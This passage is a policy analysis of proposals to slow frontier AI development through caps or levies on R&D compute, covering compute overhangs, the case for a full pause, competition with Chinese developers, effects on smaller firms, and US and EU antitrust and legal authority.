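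In Gan's equations, most of the delay from the 15% cap comes early. The cap adds 6.8 months to the first half of the takeoff period and only 0.6 months to the second, when the models are most capable. The AI Futures Project considers this a serious drawback of any constant percentage, because extra time is most valuable late in the takeoff, when the danger is greatest and AI can help with safety research. Allowing only models at least nine months old to assist with AI research would slow progress more at high capability levels, but that rule limits neither money nor compute. A spending rule could have a similar effect if the permitted share fell as capabilities rose.

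### How a limit can store up faster progress

A short restriction can lead to faster progress once it ends. Suppose regulators ban larger training runs for six months. Chips keep improving, so the same money buys more computing by the end of the ban. Researchers also keep finding better algorithms, so each operation achieves more. This stored-up potential, called an overhang, lets companies train a much stronger model when the ban ends than they could before it, and the prospect of a large jump attracts more investment.

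*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chip performance per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, a fixed budget would achieve about twice as much after six months and 15 times as much after two years. If the rule also limited experiments, and this slowed algorithmic progress to twofold a year, the two-year figure would fall to about seven times. A cap on all R&D compute should therefore let less potential progress build up than a cap on single training runs.

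felipecalerof argues that a slowdown should last through a "critical window", when AI is close enough to a danger for researchers to study it but not yet dangerous. A six-month pause well before the window merely moves it six months later. If the rebound then happens inside the window, society has less time there than it would have had without the pause. A limit that starts before the window and rises gradually until the end stretches the time inside it. It also lets out some of the overhang along the way, which matters for enforcement, because a growing overhang makes it cheaper to break the limit and more rewarding to do so.

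How much AI development speeds up when a cap is lifted depends on how fast the limit rises. The next table shows the developer whose total compute grows from one million to eight million H100-equivalents in 18 months. In this example, the cap then ends overnight, and the developer can again use 66% of its chips for capabilities. The last column uses the AI Futures Project's ratio of five times the speed for ten times the compute.

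| Type of cap | Research chips at 18 months | Increase when the cap ends | Research speeds up by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 150,000 | 35 times | 12 times |
| Rising 10% every six months | 200,000 | 26 times | 10 times |
| Proportional, 15% | 1,200,000 | 4.4 times | 2.8 times |

A slowly rising cap leaves almost as large an overhang as a fixed one. A proportional cap leaves the smallest overhang, but only because it allows the most research in the meantime. Under all three, the company can keep the extra chips to serve customers, and it could move them to research within days.

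The same problem is much larger in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US–China agreement. Forethought calculates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 while software progress stood still, and another 100-fold by 2040. If the agreement collapsed, an intelligence explosion that would have lasted a year could take two weeks in 2033 or less than a day in 2040. Forethought leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly. But software leaks more easily than hardware, and large models whose reasoning people can read may be safer than small, efficient ones whose reasoning they can't.

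An overhang is not inevitable. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that rapid progress follows only if either the rule ends suddenly or companies evade it, and developers can then catch up to where they would have been without it. Catching up may be hard because a team learns from each training run how to do the next, so a run ten times larger goes better after a year's experience with the smaller one. Slower progress also brings in less revenue and investment.

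Two other things could shrink the overhang. felipecalerof suggests that a restriction lasting perhaps five years would reduce demand for chips, and with it the experience and large-scale production that make them cheaper. Chips are also already scarce, which leaves less spare capacity to release later. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes how the AI boom drew on chip factories and digital text that existed before ChatGPT, and says that some of these advantages will run out. But scarcity may also add to the overhang by encouraging better algorithms. A reader who commented on *Cruxes for overhang* pointed out that developers under a limit would look harder for efficient methods, some of which would work even better once compute was plentiful again.

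### The case for a full pause

A gradual slowdown makes sense only if someone can tell roughly where the danger begins. felipecalerof accepts that a pause could be better if harm arrives abruptly or without warning signs, or if being close to the danger doesn't help researchers much. Preparation might also take so long that only a complete stop would allow enough time.

A pause is simpler to enforce as well. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order one with almost no preparation by requiring companies to use all their compute for outside customers. An auditor would then only have to check whether any frontier training was happening, rather than decide how much was permitted. The Project would use this as a stopgap until better rules were ready. People would still find ways to run existing models more cheaply, so capacity would keep growing.

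How bad that would be depends on the danger people expect without a pause. Forethought notes that if an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, making it faster adds little risk. If the risk is closer to 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, then years of accumulating chips could create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

A pause also becomes harder to maintain the longer it lasts. In Gan's model of two rival countries, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader if it secretly broke a new agreement, but only 5.7 months if it did so two years later, because its compute would have grown. With Gan's assumed monitoring costs, the agreement holds for about 19 months. Halving those costs extends it to nearly 32 months.

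### What Chinese developers did with fewer chips

US export controls have kept Chinese developers short of advanced chips for several years, so their record is some evidence of how AI research fares under scarcity. Mint (2026) reports that Chinese technology giants will invest less than a tenth as much in data centres in 2026 as American ones, yet Moonshot's K3 model scored 95% as high on common benchmarks as Anthropic's Fable 5. Taken alone, these figures suggest that a limit would barely slow AI.

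Chinese researchers have found real efficiency gains, and Moonshot credits K3's improvement to changes in the model's architecture and denies that it came from distillation. But most of the catching up seems to come from American work. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese models trail American models by about seven months, roughly half the 13 months that the gap in compute would predict. IFP attributes about 6.5 months of the difference to distillation, which leaves almost nothing for superior efficiency to explain. That estimate rests on scarce evidence. It could also miss some efficient methods that Chinese researchers invented and American developers copied, since a method that both sides use doesn't narrow the gap.

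Besides distilling a leader's models, a follower can wait a few months and buy the same training data for a tenth of the price, read about techniques that others have shown to work, or steal secrets. A cap on all frontier developers would remove much of this advantage, because every firm would have fewer new results to copy. The Chinese record therefore probably understates how much a general limit would slow research.

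The tighter rules in place since November 2026 are a better test of how much limits slow AI. Rented foreign computing supplied nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth, according to IFP figures in Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 has missed its expected November release, and a person familiar with Moonshot said the time between its major models could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas computing (VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026)). Tencent has also warned of slower training and delayed updates. These reports are early, and American developers began blocking distillation at about the same time, which could also slow Chinese developers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that less distillation would mainly affect updates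 to existing models, while less compute would affect the large training runs behind new ones.

The chip shortage has also hurt service to customers. Mint reports that ByteDance's video model can take ten hours to make a clip, and that some of Zhipu's services sell out within minutes. A cap on R&D compute would affect service differently, because a company could move its chips from research to serving customers. Businesses that build on existing models have hardly noticed the shortage. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the founder of an education company said that few such firms train their own models, and that those that do don't need the most powerful chips.

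### Research that would continue under a cap

A developer with less R&D compute would keep the experiments it values most and drop the rest. Most small tests of new ideas would continue. The developer would first cut back on work that requires large models, such as checking whether a promising method still works at frontier scale.

Applied science would lose less. felipecalerof cites AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of valuable research that a ban on data centres would harm. But AlphaFold is not a general-purpose model, so a cap on frontier R&D need not affect it if the rule exempts specialised models. IFP suggests that researchers and chips no longer devoted to risky automated research could be used to build more applications of this kind. Today's general models would also stay available, though projects that need a more capable one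 would have to wait. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that today's models could still transform science and medicine, because people have barely begun to use them.

Safety work is the hardest research to protect because some of it needs a lot of compute, both for experiments and for monitoring models in use. In Gan's model, which gives a sense of what an exemption might be worth, half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of the compute used for it. Raising safety's share of compute from 5% to 25% then speeds up learning by about 60%. A year of learning reduces the danger at every later capability level by 64% at the lower share and by 81% at the higher one. On these assumptions, the extra year matters more than the extra compute.

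An exemption for safety research would give companies a reason to relabel their capabilities research. Regulators would struggle to spot this because companies know far more about their own work, so the AI Futures Project would rely on publication. Its low starting share of 5% of compute also limits the damage, because progress would not speed up much even if companies used all of it for capabilities. Companies could also donate the compute to outside safety organisations.

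Honest safety research would still produce some capability gains. The Project assumes these would raise the effective capabilities share under its August rule from 5% to 10%. In Gan's equations, a 5% share lengthens the takeoff period by 15 months and a 10% share by 10 months, so the spillover would shorten the delay by a third.

Publication reduces the incentive to cheat but spreads any gains. felipecalerof warns that published research and ideas passing between companies could keep the whole field moving even if a cap restricted each company. Compulsory publication would add to this. The AI Futures Project considers a second method competitive with publication. Auditors would check that the work was really about safety, estimate how much the company could gain from any capability insights in it, and lower the required safety share if the gains were large. This would keep the findings private,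 but it relies on judgements that publication avoids.

### IFP's criteria and the benefits a limit could cost

IFP is not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, so *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by its researchers Fist, Khan and colleagues, lists five conditions that any policy should meet. The right-hand column applies them to a cap on R&D compute, which IFP doesn't do itself.

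| IFP's criterion | A cap on R&D compute |
|---|---|
| Target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm | Does badly, since it restricts harmless capabilities research too |
| Slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up | Does well, since companies can move chips to customers |
| Cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks prove unlikely | Does badly, though the compute disclosures would be useful anyway |
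| Avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage | Does well among the companies it covers, but not against those it doesn't |
| Avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse | Does fairly well if the limit is simple, less well if officials grant exemptions |

A cap would do better on the first and third criteria if it applied only after automated research passed a specified threshold of danger. This is close to IFP's definition of pacing, although IFP does not propose a fixed limit on spending. IFP expects that AI could still improve much faster under such a rule than it does today. Because the risks are hard to measure, it would be difficult to choose a threshold early enough to matter.

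Critics of a slowdown point to the benefits it would delay. IFP lists faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases, but doesn't estimate their value, which would depend on how useful the next models turn out to be. Suppose a year's delay cost $1 trillion in lost benefits and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 10 percentage points. In Gan's main case, a common rule with up to 12 months' delay lowers it by 28 points, well above that threshold. Someone who thinks the total risk is 5% would reject the delay even if it removed the danger completely.

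The loss would be smaller than a full year of AI's benefits, because customers would keep the existing models and have more computing power to run them. It would be larger if the limit lasted longer than planned or if a new medicine depended on research the cap stopped.

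## Rivals abroad, smaller firms and the law

An American cap or levy would not bind Chinese developers, and it would affect large and small American developers differently. Developers could instead agree on a limit among themselves, but that might break US antitrust law, which protects competition.

### Would a limit hand China the lead?

President Trump has written about an AI slowdown that "the only one that is happy about it is China", according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. If only American developers slowed down, the argument goes, Chinese ones would catch up and then pass them. The dangerous models would still be built, but by companies that American regulators couldn't inspect.

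Amodei accepts part of this. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei's warning that if the US slows down by more than its lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". On this view, each month of delay uses up some of the lead.

In its December 2026 analysis, ChinaTalk argues that the budget is larger than the usual seven-month estimate of the gap suggests. That estimate comes from Epoch AI, which counts from public release. American developers often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the gap. Chinese developers also save time by copying American models, data and methods. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind without that help. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy.

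ChinaTalk considers two scenarios. In the first, the US restricts research inputs, for example by limiting compute. ChinaTalk expects the US would then lose a good part of its lead but probably not all of it. In the second, American developers keep building but wait longer to release each new model. An extra six-month wait would deprive Chinese developers of about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might not change much and could even widen. Only the first scenario resembles a spending limit, because a release delay doesn't slow research inside the companies.

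By IFP's figures, each halving of compute sets a developer back a little over three months. Dean and Larsen's example cuts capabilities R&D from 66% of compute to 15%, which is slightly more than two halvings, or a delay of about seven months. Dean and Larsen estimate a year. The table shows how much of the present seven-month American lead would remain under a cap on compute.

| Delay to American developers | Chinese developers lose no time | They lose half as much time | They lose as much time |
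|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | None | 3.5 months | 7 months |
| 12 months | China leads by 5 months | 1 month | 7 months |

Counting unreleased models would add two months to the American side throughout. Nobody has measured which column is right. China's heavy use of American work suggests that the first column is too pessimistic, but the middle column still leaves little room for a second slowdown.

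The AI Futures Project similarly puts the raw American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped completely. A purely American slowdown could therefore gain a year or so at most. In an example with invented numbers, the Project supposes that regulation could reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to around 40% while the US stayed ahead of China. It also points out that American companies cannot yet keep government spies out. If they race ahead, China might steal what they build, whereas a slowdown that gave them time to improve security could leave them with a larger lead later.

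These estimates depend on how freely Chinese developers can copy American models, which is changing. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's claim that new safeguards have cut the data harvested from its models by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If such safeguards hold, the American lead should grow, but an American slowdown would do less to slow China, because Chinese developers would already be working without copying. ChinaTalk doubts the safeguards will hold completely. Resellers offer access to Claude through other countries, and an agent's actions stay visible even when its reasoning is hidden. This visibility matters most in coding, which makes up most of AI research and is where China is closest to the US.

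Qian doubts that any lead would satisfy Washington. When she asked people there how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer. She finds that many supposed Chinese advantages are weak or irrelevant to a temporary slowdown. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but it lacks the advanced chips to use it for AI. China also trails in spending. Chan testified to Congress in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

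Qian considers the objection more psychological than technical, but a government that cannot see its rival's unreleased models has some reason to want a margin for error. The rule could provide one by loosening the cap automatically if independent tests showed the gap falling below, say, three months.

Supporters of safety rules sometimes answer the China objection by saying that such rules would have little effect on the race. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect it by perhaps 1–2%, while the US has a tenfold advantage in compute. That is a good reply for testing and reporting duties, but not for a 15% cap, which would take away more than three quarters of a developer's capabilities compute.

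### Spending that moves abroad

Chinese developers have already shown how research can be moved to avoid a rule tied to one place. In 2023 the US stopped them from ordering advanced chips through overseas affiliates. Many then rented computing in foreign data centres, especially in South-east Asia, according to The Straits Times. The US did not require licences for large rentals until November 2026. Since then, the Chinese developer Moonshot has stepped up its search for computing in Europe, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* quotes a consultant who thinks intermediaries could lease computing in Japan or Kazakhstan.

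An American developer could do the same if a cap counted only chips on American soil. The cap would therefore have to cover all the R&D compute that a company and its affiliates use worldwide, and a cap on spending would have to use worldwide accounts. A company could still avoid the cap by moving its headquarters to a country without one, or researchers and investors could start a new company there.

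A levy might tempt companies to move abroad even if it slowed research no more than a cap would, because they could avoid the tax by moving. In the contest between three developers, each pays $6.7 billion under the flat levy but only $1.7 billion under the tiered levy, so the tiered levy gives them less reason to leave.

Chip controls could make it harder for developers to move abroad. A new frontier developer would need a very large number of advanced chips, and American companies design most of them. The US could require a licence for any large cluster abroad that did not follow an equivalent limit. The present rule is narrower and applies to computing for companies headquartered in China and other restricted countries. Some data centre operators that already serve such companies have until February 17, 2027 to get permission, VOA reports.

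The same controls can allow a longer American slowdown. Moonshot's next flagship model could slip to around the middle of 2027, a person familiar with the company told Reuters. But controls also push Chinese developers towards chips from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, which Washington cannot license. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 is "a critical year" for finding out whether those chips can sustain long training runs. Amodei wants Congress to pass three more chip bills, which thezvi lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

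The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could gain years or even decades, compared with about one year if the US acted alone. It would also be much harder to arrange. The US and China would each want proof of how the other used its compute, perhaps from devices that monitor data centre networks. They would also have to find undeclared chips, known as "dark compute". Amodei argues that such a deal needs "ironclad verifiability" or must be so limited that cheating would not threaten a country's military survival. A modest cap on R&D compute might meet the second condition, because a country that discovered the other was cheating would still have its chips and could speed up again.

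The two countries are politically far from such a deal. Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, has proposed a negotiated freeze on training and releasing new models. But the state newspaper China Daily dismissed Amodei's September plan as a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed a hotline the White House had set up with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline might build some trust, but it doesn't limit spending or compute.

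### Smaller developers at home

Whether a limit helps or harms smaller developers depends mostly on its design. The next table compares three invented companies that each use 66% of their compute for capabilities R&D.

| Research chips, thousands | Today | Fixed cap of 150 | Proportional cap of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader with 1,000 chips in all | 660 | 150 | 150 |
| Follower with 200 | 132 | 132, could grow to 150 | 30 |
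| Start-up with 20 | 13 | 13, could grow to 150 | 3 |

The fixed cap restrains only the leader and lets the others catch up in research compute. Under the proportional cap, the leader still has 50 times as many research chips as the start-up, which has hardly enough left to do any research. A freeze on all frontier training would be even harsher on followers, since they could not improve their models however many chips they bought.

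Smaller developers object most to a freeze. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates backs, told NPR that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model today dominate the market. He estimates that his institute is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that a privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of the few companies with the most compute, capital and distribution. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, warned that smaller rivals might have to sell themselves to the leaders or close.

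These objections are strong against a freeze or a proportional cap but much weaker against a fixed cap. Even a fixed cap, however, would equalise only research. The leading developer would keep its customers and cash, and it could use the chips it no longer needed for research to undercut smaller rivals on price. The strength of the objections also depends on which developers the rule covers. An American rule that did not reach developers in Toronto or Abu Dhabi would help them by slowing their American rivals.

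The AI Futures Project's August rule would be especially hard on new companies. A start-up still building its first model has no outside customers to use the required 70% of its compute, so most of its chips would sit idle. Exempting companies below a certain amount of compute would solve this and also spare them the cost of audits, which can be high. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it.

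### The cartel charge

Some critics think the leading developers want a slowdown for their own benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous. But he notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

The American Conservative goes further and calls the plan a cartel, a group of competitors that agree to limit competition. It argues that frontier developers spend enormous sums to keep up with one another, and that pacing would let them spend less without fear that a more aggressive rival would overtake them. It compares Amodei's plan to two episodes in American history. Railway cartels lobbied for a rule that every company must publish its rates, which exposed any member that secretly charged customers less. In the Great Depression, the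 president of General Electric promoted government-backed trade associations to keep prices high, and his ideas helped to shape the National Recovery Administration. In the article's view, inspectors who check that AI developers are slowing down would expose those that break the agreement, just as published rates exposed railways that undercut the cartel.

Economic theory supports part of this charge. In the Tullock contest, an equal cut in spending raises every developer's profit, so developers would have a reason to want a cap even if AI were harmless.

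Even if leading developers support a rule out of self-interest, the rule is not necessarily bad. An ordinary cartel sells less and charges more, whereas a cap on R&D compute would free chips for customers, so it might make existing services cheaper while delaying better ones. The proposals also differ in how much they would benefit the leaders. A fixed cap would remove much of a leader's research advantage, and a flat levy would remove the extra profit, because developers would pay the government what they saved on the race. Leading developers that supported a levy, or a fixed cap well below their current level of research, would be harder to accuse of self-interest than ones that asked for a freeze.

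Having the government impose the rule does not fully answer the charge, because the National Recovery Administration also had government support. Much depends on whether officials set the limit independently and whether developers that did not help write it can still compete.

### More developers at the frontier

If a fixed cap let followers catch up, more companies would reach the frontier. In most economic models of AI races, this raises the risk of disaster, because each company has less to lose and more reason to skimp on safety. The models are highly simplified, though, and nobody has tested the result on real developers.

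Having more frontier developers would probably reduce the danger of a single company becoming too powerful. It would also give customers more choice if one developer had to withdraw an unsafe model. But inspectors would have more companies to watch, spies would have more targets, and accidents would probably become more likely. Applying the same safety duties to every company that reaches the frontier would address the risk of accidents without shutting newcomers out.

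### Why a private agreement is risky

If three developers agreed among themselves to spend no more than $10 billion each on research, they could end up in court, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits any "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". If Congress ordered the same cap, they would have to obey it.

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts judge such agreements in one of two ways. They condemn the worst kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, so companies cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Felstead thinks a court could readily see a joint pause as an agreement to restrict output, a classic example of what the act forbids. A pact on R&D spending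 would limit an input rather than a product, but it might face the same objection because it would delay new products.

The terms that make a pause agreement credible would also make it look, in court, more like a bargain among rivals about when to sell their products. An article in Lawfare quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. A spending pact would also require developers to check one another's budgets or compute, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the exchange of competitively sensitive information as a separate antitrust concern. Developers might reduce this second risk by reporting to an outside auditor who kept the figures secret.

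A developer that slows down on its own does not face these problems, because the law applies only where there is an agreement. It can be hard to tell a developer's own decision from an agreement. OpenAI's charter promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead argues that a promise only to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision, while assisting a rival would presumably need the rival's consent.

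### The consumers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the company behind Grok, also known as xAI) in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent subscribers across the country, and they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

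Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, describes the plaintiffs' evidence. Most of it dates from September 12, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and the heads of the other three companies' AI businesses publicly supported him. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement by employees, which mentions "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They object to the companies agreeing among themselves. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, and they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes.

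The public statements look like weak evidence of a deal. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and the only commitment Anthropic made on its own was to outside evaluators. None of the four companies announced a shared limit on spending, compute or release dates. The plaintiffs might have a stronger case if private messages showed more detailed promises. Sam Altman's reply could also matter. Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin work on providing confidence in AI safety.

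These reports appeared the day after the plaintiffs filed the suit, when the companies had not yet commented. It is unclear how far the case has progressed since. Whatever its outcome, it shows that a developer thinking of joining a spending pact has to consider private lawsuits as well as government enforcement.

### Proposed safe harbours

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects companies if they meet certain conditions. Amodei has asked for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for some safety discussions. Felstead suggests four ways to protect safety collaborations in general, and the last column of the table applies them to a pact on spending.

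| Proposal | Who would act | What it would offer | Use for a spending pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Congress | The rule of reason, and actual instead of triple damages | Good for a temporary limit tied to a specific danger |
| Copy the exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Congress | Freedom to share information about risks | Covers the exchange of information but not the limit itself |
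| Issue new guidelines on collaboration | Justice Department and FTC | Clarity about what the agencies will accept | Moderate, since consumers could still sue |
| Request a business review | Justice Department, if the companies ask | The department's view of one particular plan | Moderate, for the same reason |

The research act already protects many joint projects, but it expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would amend it to allow such restrictions if they clearly reduced a risk and followed a transparent, temporary and reviewable process. The discovery of a dangerous new capability, for example, could trigger a restriction. A permanent cap on spending would have trouble meeting those conditions.

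New guidelines would be quicker than a law. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against withdrawing them, and Felstead takes this as a sign that the agency might write new ones.

A safe harbour would allow developers to cooperate without requiring it. Any developer could stay out or leave later, and in the Tullock contest each gains by breaking away. A statute avoids both the antitrust problem and the risk of developers breaking away, at least for the companies it covers.

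### Who could impose a cap or levy in the United States

Congress has the clearest power to limit R&D spending or compute, and a levy would need its approval because it is a tax. The president might be able to act without Congress. The AI Futures Project says some of its proposals may need Congress, but it mentions the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, as a possible way to restrict the supply of compute. It also thinks an agency able to force companies to accept audits may need a new law. Companies would probably sue a president who used existing powers for this new purpose.

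States could act too. California would be the most important, because most of the leading American developers have their headquarters there and its law SB 53 already imposes safety duties on them. But a state cap would be easier to escape than a national one, since a company could move to another state without leaving the US. The federal government might also try to block a state cap. Parekh notes that Trump signed an order about a year ago to limit state AI laws.

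Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says Congress should not override state laws unless it passes a federal law at least as strong as the company's proposals.

A federal cap or levy looks unlikely in the near future. Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of leading AI companies signed in September, is voluntary. Parekh reports that some senators want a special committee on AI. But even with Democrats in control of both houses from January, the bill that Senate Democrats are preparing would need two thirds of the votes in each house to overcome a veto.

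The developers who favour pacing aren't asking for a limit on spending or compute either. Amodei's November plan would let an agency stop a company from training a model that is too capable for its safeguards, which Parekh describes as close to a licence to train. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but they gave the government no role in enforcing them.

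### Who could impose one in the European Union

In the European Union, a cap would need new legislation, proposed by the European Commission and approved by the European Parliament and the member states' governments. An EU-wide levy would be harder to pass, because tax measures generally need the consent of every member state. A single country could tax research on its own territory, but developers could avoid the tax by using data centres elsewhere.

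Under European competition law, developers could not easily agree among themselves to slow down. Felstead's 2025 paper quotes an EU regulation that supports joint research when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets. But supporters of an agreement between rivals to do less research would have to justify it on safety grounds.

The EU's greatest difficulty would be applying a cap outside Europe, since the leading developers do most of their research in the US. It could make compliance with a worldwide cap a condition of selling AI models in Europe. But a developer that thought it was about to win the race might give up its European customers and exceed the cap.
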